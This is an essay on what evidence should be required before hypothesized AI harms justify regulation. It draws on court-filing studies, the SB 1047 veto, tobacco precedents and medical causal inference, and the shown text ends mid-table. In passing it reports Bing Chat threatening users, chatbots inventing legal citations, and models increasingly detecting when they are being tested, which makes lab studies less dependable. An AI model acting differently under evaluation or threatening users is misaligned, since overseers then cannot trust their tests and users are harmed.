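# What evidence should be required before a hypothesized AI harm justifies a rule

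## What is a hypothesized harm, and why are some harms hard to measure?

A hypothesized harm is one for which someone has described a path from cause to effect, but nobody has yet established whether it occurs or how large it is. Many of the harms that legislators, regulators and judges weigh when deciding how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) are hypothesized, especially those attributed to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. For example, AI output might crowd out human work, fake media might reduce trust in real media, and reliance on chatbots might leave people knowing less. These harms are hard to measure. Lawmakers who act on one may restrict something useful for no gain, but waiting may let damage build up. People who agree about AI in general can still disagree about how much evidence should be required before such a harm justifies a rule.

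### AI in the courts

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, observers of the American courts have worried that chatbots would make lawsuits so cheap to write that courts could not keep up, and that vulnerable people would wait longer for justice. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a November 2026 article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes researchers' attempt to measure how much AI-assisted text reaches state courts by looking for signs of AI drafting in complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of complaints with such signs rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The rise was steepest among people without lawyers. The share of their complaints with these signs went from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits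 Surged* (2026), while about a third of attorneys' complaints showed the same signs. The researchers excluded debt-collection suits and, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), believe that nobody had tried to measure this in state trial courts before.

Even this first step was difficult because AI detectors look for stylistic habits, which are hard to distinguish in legal writing, with its narrow vocabulary and stock phrases. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. To calibrate their detectors, the Stanford researchers needed filings that they knew AI had helped write. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists rulings in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI,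 typically citations to nonexistent cases. The researchers combined filings from such cases with a set of controls and estimated what share of new complaints resembled the known AI filings more than they did filings from before ChatGPT. They call their estimates conservative, which seems right because careful editing may remove most traces of AI from a draft.

However, the estimate includes all AI-assisted complaints, not just the extra ones that prompted the worry. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study, told Focal News that many self-represented litigants use AI in place of an internet search or a trip to the library. If a person would have sued anyway, using a chatbot doesn't increase the number of complaints.

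Detecting extra lawsuits requires many years of case counts, which the federal courts have. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. Their share was almost flat before the release, changing by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, and then rose by about three points a year. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found nearly the same rise, from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in 2025. Neither paper claims to show that AI caused the rise.

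### Four claims inside one argument

An argument that AI does some harm usually contains four claims. The first is that the mechanism, the chain of steps by which AI is said to produce the harm, could work. The second is that the harm occurs, and the third is about its size. The fourth is about attribution, which means showing that an observed change is due to AI and not to something else.

In the court example, the proposed mechanism is that chatbots make complaints easier to draft, so more people file, and cases wait longer because the number of judges stays the same. The detector studies support the early part of this chain, since they show that people use AI to draft complaints.

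Whether the harm occurs is less clear. In Cohen-Sasson's figures, self-represented filings rose by 54.7%, from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, but all civil filings rose by only 2.9%, so the mix of filers changed much more than the total. Self-represented cases can still take up a lot of a court's time, which Shah and Levy tried to measure by counting docket entries (the motions, responses, orders and hearings that a case generates). By mid-2025, the volume of entries from self-represented cases in their first 180 days was 158% above its pre-AI average in each court. That is good evidence of extra work but weaker evidence of delay for other people, which was the harm that observers feared. The 2.9% and 158% figures also give very different impressions of how large that harm is.

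The evidence is weakest on how much of the rise in self-represented filings AI caused. After ChatGPT's release, the quarterly average rose by about 2,270 filings, which is about 35% of the new total. Cohen-Sasson also built a measure of AI-like drafting from sentence length, word variety and words that chatbots use often. In the two case categories with the strongest rise, it identifies only 9.8% of self-represented complaints beyond the pre-ChatGPT baseline. The measure may miss a good deal of AI text, people may have taken a chatbot's advice and then written the complaint themselves, or something other than AI may have brought many of them to court. As Shah and Levy argue, the timing of the rise makes it hard to believe that AI played no part, but AI could account for most of the increase or a modest share of it.

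People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Among finished cases whose complaints did not use a standard court form, courts dismissed 61.1% of those that Cohen-Sasson's measure flagged as AI-like and 53.6% of the rest. This difference does not establish that AI is filling the courts with bad cases, because people whose cases no lawyer would take may also be the most likely to turn to a chatbot. Many recent cases are also still pending, and their outcomes could change the comparison. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the Stanford institute who did not work on its study, told Focal News that the use of AI in drafting "doesn't imply anything about quality."

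The dispute over detectors has the same limit, because even a perfect detector would show how many people draft with AI but not how many sued because of it. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 1,600 federal complaints and found AI text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy benchmark they cite did not include legal text. Shah and Levy's own check partly answers this objection, since the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period, but it does not show how much AI text the detector misses.

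### Why some harms go unmeasured

Some AI harms are fairly easy to count. When a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot made up, there is a dated document, an opponent with reason to complain and a judge who may write a ruling about it. Stanford HAI puts the number of legal cases with such citations at more than 1,700. Charlotin's database leaves out fake citations that no court noticed, so the true number is higher, but nobody doubts that the problem exists or that AI causes it. News From The States reports that bar associations and state court systems are already issuing guidance in response.

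If extra filings delay every other court case by a few days, the total loss may be large even though no single litigant loses enough to protest. Other harms have no identifiable victim. An illustrator who does not get a commission has no way of knowing that the client used an image generator, so she cannot sue, complain or answer a survey about it.

A slow onset also makes a harm harder to measure, because each year's change can look like ordinary variation. In the federal filings, Cohen-Sasson found a change in slope but no statistically significant jump when ChatGPT was released. Detecting a change in slope takes years of data.

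Researchers could see it only because courts had kept count since long before chatbots existed. Most things people fear AI will damage have no such baseline. For example, we can know how readily readers believed news photographs in 2015 only if someone asked them that year, in words a later survey could repeat.

A baseline doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Researchers usually estimate that with a comparison group of people, places or firms that the suspected cause did not reach. Shah and Levy explain that they had no such group because every internet user got access to each new model at the same time. They could only compare the years after ChatGPT with the years before it, so anything else that changed in those years could also explain a difference. Researchers might instead compare people who use AI more with people who use it less, but that requires detailed usage data,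 and the companies that run the chatbots hold most of it. Lacking a more direct measure, Cohen-Sasson had to infer AI use from prose style.

When these conditions hold, the absence of proof is weak evidence either way, because a harm that nobody could have detected may be large or may not exist. Three such harms come up often in debates over AI rules.

Market dilution is the theory that large numbers of non-infringing AI works reduce demand for the human works the AI was trained on. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had to close to submissions for a time in February 2023, after AI-generated stories helped push submissions to five times the usual level. That increase does not show that readers bought fewer human-written stories.

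Trust may erode if people who know how easy it is to make fakes start to doubt genuine material too. That doubt would make it easier for people to dismiss real evidence against them, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend." According to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, defense attorneys have already begun to use this kind of "deepfake defense."

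Epistemic degradation is a decline in people's knowledge, reasoning or shared sources of information. A trainee who leaves the hard parts of a job to a chatbot may never learn to do them, and nobody will notice while the chatbot is available.

### Who has to prove what

A decision about a rule cannot always wait until researchers have settled all four claims. The side that bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses if it does not. An unproven harm therefore means no rule if the burden lies with the people who want one, while unproven safety means a restriction if it lies with the people who want to sell or use the product. The evidence threshold is a separate matter, namely how probable a harm must be to justify a given rule. Who bears the burden matters little when a harm is well measured, because good evidence will be available whichever side has to supply it, but it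 may determine the outcome when nobody can measure the harm.

A government can err by regulating something harmless or by leaving something harmful alone. Suppose courts barred people without lawyers from using AI to draft complaints. If AI is not what burdens the courts, the ban would take away the only legal help some of these people can afford. Cohen-Sasson points out that being heard may have value even for someone who loses, and that more filings at a steady win rate would mean more people win. If AI is the cause and the courts do nothing, everyone with a pending case waits longer. More judges would help, but only Congress can create new federal judgeships, and the courts cannot simply decline to hear cases.

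Requiring more evidence before acting makes the first error rarer and the second more common. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each error would do, and a short formula can use those two amounts to express the threshold as a probability.

The burden of regulating something harmless depends on how much the rule restricts. A disclosure duty is usually the lightest, because people may go on doing what they did but have to tell others about it. A conduct duty prescribes how they must do it, and a ban stops them from doing it. This ranking is rough, since a disclosure duty that covers millions of people can impose a greater total burden than a ban on something hardly anyone does. The lightest rule is also not always the most sensible. Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* reproduces a court policy that rejects any requirement to disclose AI use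 in a pleading, but obliges everyone to review AI-generated content thoroughly before submitting it. That conduct duty requires more work than a label would, but it targets the actual problem, false content, and leaves alone the many filers whose AI-assisted work is accurate.

### An example: labels on AI-generated news images

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require news outlets to label any AI-generated images they publish. The bill's supporters say unlabelled AI images make people distrust all images, including genuine photographs.

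The mechanism is plausible, because readers who have been fooled a few times, or have heard that others were, might start to doubt everything. To show that the harm occurs, supporters would need evidence that people have become less willing to believe genuine photographs. A general rise in suspicion would not be enough, because some suspicion is healthy when fakes are common. The size of the harm depends on how many readers are affected and what their doubt leads to, which could range from ignoring a picture to refusing to believe that a massacre took place. The cause may be the hardest thing to establish, because trust in the news could fall for political reasons unrelated to AI, and readers also see AI images on social media, in advertisements and in messages from friends, none of which the bill would cover.

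The bill is fairly mild because it only requires disclosure. The legislature could go further by requiring outlets to verify the origin of every picture before publishing it, or by banning AI-generated images from the news altogether. If unlabelled images do no harm, a labelling rule would waste some staff time and cause some arguments about whether a photograph counts as AI-generated once software has brightened the shadows. A ban would also deprive readers of every useful illustration that an outlet could not have made or afforded another way. The same incomplete evidence about trust may therefore be enough to justify the label but not the ban.

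## Why do AI policy debates disagree about waiting for evidence?

The best-known dispute over how much evidence an AI rule needs was about Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon built with AI's help. No model had caused a catastrophe of that kind. Opponents took this as a reason to wait, while supporters answered that the proof opponents wanted would come only when a catastrophe happened.

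### The veto of SB 1047

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter against the bill from Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress, who wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. But he refused to settle for a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities."

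These positions are compatible because a trajectory analysis, which would use models' rate of improvement to project what they will soon be able to do, could justify a rule before anyone gets hurt. Newsom did not explain who should carry out the analysis or what result would have persuaded him to sign. In the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks," which suggests he found it easier to act on harms that had already occurred.

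Newsom also objected to how SB 1047 selected models, which was by size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, while a large one might be doing something routine. Someone convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe might still doubt that this bill would prevent one. An argument for a rule therefore needs evidence that the rule would work, as well as evidence of the harm.

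Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped draft it, and he rejected any suggestion that it had no empirical basis. He pointed out that the companies building advanced models acknowledged the risks themselves.

### The case for evidence first

Five days before the veto of SB 1047, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), which cited the bill as a sign of how little their field agreed on what evidence should count. They argued that "highly committal policy" requires evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard," because a major law may do more harm than good if legislators do not understand the risk it addresses. They did not define either phrase. A ban on releasing powerful models would presumably count as highly committal,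 but a public registry of such models presumably would not, since they suggested that one might be useful.

The 17 researchers wanted studies of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. If a chatbot gives out only instructions that anyone could find online, restricting it will not make people much safer. The researchers also expected considerably riskier models soon, and asked for an early-warning system combining laboratory tests with monitoring of real-world misuse.

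Newsom had asked three experts to advise the state on AI. In the resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a broad view of evidence. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They accept historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Medicine can insist on randomized trials because its methods are mature, but they consider the science of AI evaluation immature.

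In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 other scholars made a similar case in *Science* (introduced in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*). Their proposals don't have to wait for proof of a particular harm. They wanted governments to encourage testing before a model's release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also favoured defences that would be useful with or without AI, such as more secure software.

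Other people have cited a lack of evidence to argue for doing less, and not all of them have looked at the evidence that exists. Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford center on geopolitics and technology, described action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist," in a remark that Casper and colleagues quote. But the first International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in January 2025, had listed bias among the harms with clear evidence.

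### Who produces the evidence

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that a government that acts only on existing evidence will systematically neglect some harms, because the evidence available at any moment is a skewed sample of what researchers could find out.

AI policy debates disagree about waiting for evidence partly because companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing, in February 2023, and users soon found that it sometimes threatened them. The company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some evidence is never written down because lawyers advise employees that a memo about a danger may help the other side in a lawsuit.

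Companies also pay for much of the research. Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for a large technology company or received money from one. That 88% includes anyone who received even a single old grant, so it shows how common such ties are but not how much they affect results. Casper and colleagues raise the same concern about the 2024 statement, which did not list ties that five of its 17 signatories had to for-profit companies. The later *Science* paper does list its authors' company ties.

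Some harms are harder to measure than others, which skews the evidence even if everyone involved is honest. Developers can fairly easily train a language model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect. A legislature that acted only on well-measured harms would address invented court citations and ignore illustrators' lost commissions, even if the lost commissions did more harm.

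Casper and colleagues argue that whether to wait for evidence depends on the kind of rule. In their terms, substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. They argue the opposite for process rules, because a duty to document and report produces the missing evidence, and they list 15 regulatory goals for process regulation.

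### The tobacco and fossil-fuel precedents

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have often demanded more proof in order to delay regulation. The California report describes two well-known cases. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. American cigarette packs carried no federal warning until 1966. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

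In both cases the companies held findings that contradicted what they told the public. Casper and colleagues do not identify comparable hidden findings at an AI company. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives. Some commenters on their draft thought the comparison unfair because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. Hiscott concedes that some AI leaders draw attention to the dangers themselves, but she offers the cynical explanation that frightened regulators may turn to those same leaders for guidance.

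AI companies are much more open about some dangers than others. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. But in a 2024 transparency index that the California report cites, major developers scored an average of only 15% for disclosing their models' downstream impact. Researchers would need that information to find out whether AI is displacing illustrators or weakening people's skills.

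By the time tobacco companies began to spread doubt, independent researchers had already linked smoking to cancer. Many hypothesized AI harms have no such finding to dispute, so a company that says "we do not know yet" may be telling the truth, even if the answer is also convenient. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also famous because their harms turned out to be real, so they don't show how often industries that asked for more evidence were right. These precedents are a good reason to let outsiders see what companies know, but a weaker reason to ban a product before anyone knows much about it.

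### What commenters send to federal agencies

Scholars use the term "information capture" for the danger that regulated firms supply so much technical material that they gain control over a regulator's decision. If AI companies were overwhelming regulators with favourable research in this way, one might expect to see it in the comments that US agencies invite on possible rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 40 federal dockets on AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Dockets are the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information.

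The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed mass mailings, files without readable text and attachments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked it against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. About four in five of the citations it extracted were correct. They sorted commenters into six groups and sources into research articles, legal materials, government resources and websites. They then compared the groups using statistical models that adjusted for comment length.

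Businesses cited less than every other kind of organization, but more than individuals. In comments of the same length, trade associations included about 1.7 times as many citations as businesses, and universities, civil society groups and government bodies included more than twice as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

Roughly half of the business comments cited the company's own work, a rate not reliably different from self-citation in the other groups. Just 38 organizations, of several kinds, accounted for 55% of all self-citation. Preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, made up about 42% of all research citations, and no group relied on them more than the others did.

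Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. They also suggest that when companies call for evidence-based policy but supply so little evidence, the call may be a delaying tactic. A count of citations cannot establish that, because a company can usefully tell an agency how its product works or what a rule would cost it without citing anything, and a long reference list can be one-sided. The business group also includes any firm that commented, whether or not it develops AI.

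The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their citations, what the cited websites contained or whether any of it influenced a regulator. They left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put a technical report. They also note that companies can influence policy in other ways, such as lobbying and testifying to Congress. And if industry shapes research at the source, as Casper and colleagues fear, this method would miss that influence when a university cites an industry-funded study, because it would count the citation as a university citing research.

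### How far the two sides agree

The two sides mostly agree on what governments should do now. Both want developers to disclose more, outsiders to test models and someone to keep a record of harms. Bommasani and his co-authors also warn, in *Science*, that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and they give the same tobacco and fossil-fuel examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, also calls for reporting by frontier developers that would generate evidence.

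The 2024 signatories and Casper and colleagues differ mostly in emphasis. The signatories worry most about a major law that rests on a misunderstanding, while Casper and colleagues worry about delay. Neither group says how much evidence would be enough for a substantive rule, so even if every disclosure law on both their lists passed, they could still disagree about the next bill like SB 1047.

One proposal is to settle that in advance. Shortly after the veto, a commentator in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, recommended "if-then commitments," which make certain protections mandatory once a model shows a given capability. For instance, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to secure it against theft. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what should happen if it does. The 2024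 statement included a similar request for a blueprint matching possible conditions to policy responses.

This works best for dangers that a laboratory can test for. A trigger for market dilution would have to be something like a fall in illustrators' income, and people would then argue about whether AI had caused it.

Gathering evidence first also takes time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for starting with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and using what they reveal to design stricter rules later. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article in Transformer, objects that this sequence hardly fits the civilizational catastrophe Amodei himself warns about.

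### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma." AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries, and it makes no specific policy recommendations.

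The evidence they review is uneven. They describe the harms from AI-generated media as well supported, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe those harms are. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Laboratory studies are also becoming less dependable, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

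Some of the evidence that SB 1047's opponents thought was missing arrived fairly soon. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. A legislature that waited a year or two after the veto would have known more about both dangers.

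Waiting is less useful when nobody is tracking the harm. It can even make the harm harder to study, because the comparison groups disappear. A researcher who wants to know how chatbots affect trainees needs some trainees who do not use them, and each year there may be fewer. In such cases, a government that waits without collecting data accepts the risks of delay and learns little.

### The case against acting on speculative harms

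The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better estimates are possible for the most extreme scenarios. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they call it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do almost any cognitive task as well as a person) because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires. No such record exists for an AI takeover, so if one expert says 1% and another says 50%, neither can show that the other is wrong.

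Acting on a bad estimate can also do harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a priority and to rely on resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. In their 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they compare resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

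This position is appealing because it does not depend on anyone's forecast. A hospital that secures its computers is safer from human hackers even if AI never becomes much more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, warning that those that fail to invest heavily in resilience will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, disputes that "speculative risks" can be treated as a separate category and given low priority. An event can be likely even though it has never happened. A legislature that declines to act is also betting on how likely the harm is, whether or not it puts a number on it. Resilience still requires governments to judge which dangers are likely enough to prepare for first, because no government can pay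 for every defence at once.

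## Can a plausible mechanism count as evidence?

When there is no record of a harm occurring, the argument for a rule often rests on a proposed mechanism. Researchers in medicine and toxicology have faced this situation for much longer than AI policymakers have. They distinguish outcome evidence, which shows that people exposed to something fall ill more often, from mechanistic evidence, which shows how the exposure could make them ill. They count a mechanism as evidence, but they give it far more weight when experiments support its steps than when it is merely plausible.

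### Bradford Hill's lecture

In *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture he gave in January 1965, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill asked when doctors may conclude that an association, such as one between a dusty workplace and lung disease, is a case of cause and effect. He suggested considering nine things:

- how strong the association is
- whether different people have found it in different places
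- whether it is specific to certain diseases and certain workers
- whether the exposure came first
- whether more exposure goes with more disease
- whether a causal link is biologically plausible
- whether it fits what else doctors know about the disease
- whether removing the exposure helps
- whether something similar does similar harm

Hill thought none of his nine considerations could settle whether an association was causal, and he required none of them. He called plausibility "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand," because it depends on what biologists know at the time. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous for a ship's passenger to blame his typhus on vermin, though lice do carry the disease.

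Hill's best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one death expected from national rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when less than one death was expected. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill accepted the figures as proof of a grave hazard. Outcome evidence can therefore be enough without a known mechanism, at least when the effect is enormous. Few AI harms are likely to cause a sixteenfold increase in a recorded cause of death.

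Hill ended with a passage called "The Case for Action." He held that scientists should judge evidence without regard to its consequences, but that the decision to act should take them into account. Doctors might restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence," because a mistake would do no great harm. Fair evidence might be enough to replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace. He wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people burn a fuel they disliked at home, or give up cigarettes, fats and sugar.

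In Hill's examples, the evidence required before acting depends on how much harm a mistaken action would do, and he gave no numbers for any of them. He also said little about the harm of waiting, although he warned that requiring very strong evidence does not mean answering every critic before acting.

### Russo and Williamson's thesis

Some philosophers give mechanisms a larger role than Hill did. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in medicine need evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, says more precisely that to establish that A causes B, one normally has to establish that they are correlated even after allowing for other factors, and that some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation. Showing that such a mechanism exists is enough,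 even if its details are unknown.

The main argument for the thesis is that a correlation can have many explanations. The sample may be too small, a third factor may cause both variables, or both may have risen in the same years, as coeliac disease and HIV did. In Williamson's example, a large study found a correlation between the highest levels of mobile phone call time and certain cancers, and a Swedish study confirmed it. Reviewers judged the evidence for a mechanism weak, so they considered chance or bias the more likely explanation, but they did not rule out a causal link.

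Supporters of evidence-based medicine usually reject this approach. They rank types of evidence, with clinical studies near the top and reasoning from mechanisms at or near the bottom. One training guide that Williamson reproduces ranks animal and test-tube research below opinions. Illari (2011) objects in *Mechanistic evidence* that the thesis is ambiguous, including about how much evidence of a mechanism it requires, and defends only two weaker versions.

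Hill's nickel refiners also look like a counterexample. Williamson can reply that good enough outcome studies may rule out every explanation except a causal one, and so show that some mechanism exists, even if nobody knows what it is. This reply preserves the thesis but makes it less demanding, since outcome studies alone can then establish both a correlation and the existence of a mechanism. The thesis matters most when outcome studies are small or open to other explanations, as they are for the rise in lawsuits by people without lawyers.

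Williamson also distinguishes establishing a causal claim from acting on it as a precaution. Acting on an unestablished claim may make sense if the measure imposes little burden or if doing nothing could do serious harm.

### Ethylene oxide

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer in humans. Group 1 substances cause cancer, Group 2A substances probably do, Group 2B substances possibly do, and Group 3 substances are those IARC cannot classify. In 1987 IARC placed ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical instruments, in Group 2A.

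IARC's *Ethylene Oxide* (1994) moved the gas up to Group 1 because of evidence on its mechanism, although the evidence from humans was still "limited." The largest study of sterilization workers implied that a working lifetime at one part per million would raise the rate of blood and lymphatic cancers by about 20%, an increase that other causes could easily produce. But ethylene oxide reacts directly with DNA and causes tumours in rats and mice. Eleven of 14 studies of exposed workers' blood cells found abnormal chromosomes, and 20 of 23 found a subtler sign of damage, in which the two copies of a chromosome swap segments. Workers with more exposure generally had more damage. When IARC reviewed the gas again in 2012, the human evidence was still limited, and the reviewers wrote that they had "relied heavily" on the mechanism.

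Scientists had much more than a plausible mechanism. They had observed its middle steps in the people at risk and its final step in animals, and the studies of workers weakly supported the same conclusion.

IARC gives less weight to a mechanism that no other evidence supports. Under the rules in IARC (2019), strong mechanistic evidence alone usually puts a substance only in Group 2B, and "strong" means consistent results from several experimental systems. In March 2026 IARC put cumyl hydroperoxide, an industrial chemical, in Group 2B on that basis. It put TCPP, a flame retardant that had also caused cancer in animals, in Group 2A.

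Experts still disagree about how much a mechanism should count. Williamson (2019), in *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity*, explains that under the procedure IARC used in 2018, mechanistic evidence alone would have left a substance in Group 3. IARC now checks each substance against ten characteristics that carcinogens often share. Korchevskiy and Wylie (2025), who dispute its reclassification of talc, argue that such a checklist can mislead unless someone has proved how the substance causes cancer. IARC partly concedes this point by warning in its own rules that harmless substances can also cause oxidative stress, one of the ten characteristics.

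### The CAST heart-drug trial

Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea by randomly giving patients a drug or a placebo. It enrolled people whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the first step of the mechanism held for them. The researchers stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the people taking them were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo.

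The mechanism had only two steps, and the first was well established. The second failed because preventing the extra beats did not prevent the deaths. The drugs were also harming patients in a way the researchers could not explain. Without the placebo group, doctors might have blamed the deaths on the patients' heart disease.

CAST tested a mechanism for a benefit, so its lesson applies to remedies as well as to predicted harms. For example, readers might notice labels on AI-generated images, as planned, and still not regain any trust in photographs.

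### Why long chains are weak

Most proposed AI harms involve more than two steps. Suppose someone argues that chatbots will make a profession less competent. Trainees give the hard parts of their work to a chatbot, they learn less as a result, they do not catch up later, their employers fail to correct the problem, and clients get worse service. If each of these five steps is 80% likely and they are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

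0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So someone who finds every step convincing should still think that this chain will probably break somewhere.

A chain also cannot be more probable than its least probable step, which is easy to forget when different people assess different steps. Williamson found an example in IARC's 2018 review of styrene, an ingredient of plastics. The reviewers thought that if styrene causes cancer, it does so only after the body turns it into another chemical, styrene-7,8-oxide. But based on the human and animal studies alone, they would have rated styrene a probable carcinogen and the oxide only a possible one. Those ratings are inconsistent, because on their account styrene could not cause cancer unless the oxide did. The final ratings were consistent only because separate mechanistic evidence raised the oxide to "probable" as well.

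Steps are often dependent, meaning that learning that one holds would change the probability of the others. For example, if chatbots become very capable, trainees may rely on them more and also see less reason to catch up later. If the first of five steps is 80% likely, and each later step is 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of about 65%. If the five steps always held or failed together, it would be 80%.

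Dependence can also make a chain weaker. The more a trainee's work suffers, the more likely an employer is to notice and step in, which makes a later step less likely. Estimating the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, and then multiplying the estimates, accounts for both cases.

This calculation is easy to abuse. A sceptic can lower the probability to 11% just by dividing the same story into ten steps and giving each 80%. A harm may also have several possible causes. If two independent chains lead to it and each has a 33% chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 55%.

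### What a null result is worth

A study has a null result when it finds no statistically significant effect. This result is more reassuring when the study has more power, which is the probability that it would detect the harm if the harm were real.

Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a certain AI harm is real. We run a study that has a 30% chance of detecting the harm if it is real (30% power) and a 5% chance of finding it if it isn't (the false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 harms like this one, 300 would be real, and such studies would miss 210 of them. They would also correctly find nothing in 665 of the other 700 cases. The harm would be real in 210 of these 875 null results, so a null result lowers our estimate only from 30% to 24%.

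With 90% power, the studies would miss only 30 of the 300 real harms. The probability of harm after a null result would then be 30 out of 695, or about 4%.

| Study | Before the study | After a null result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
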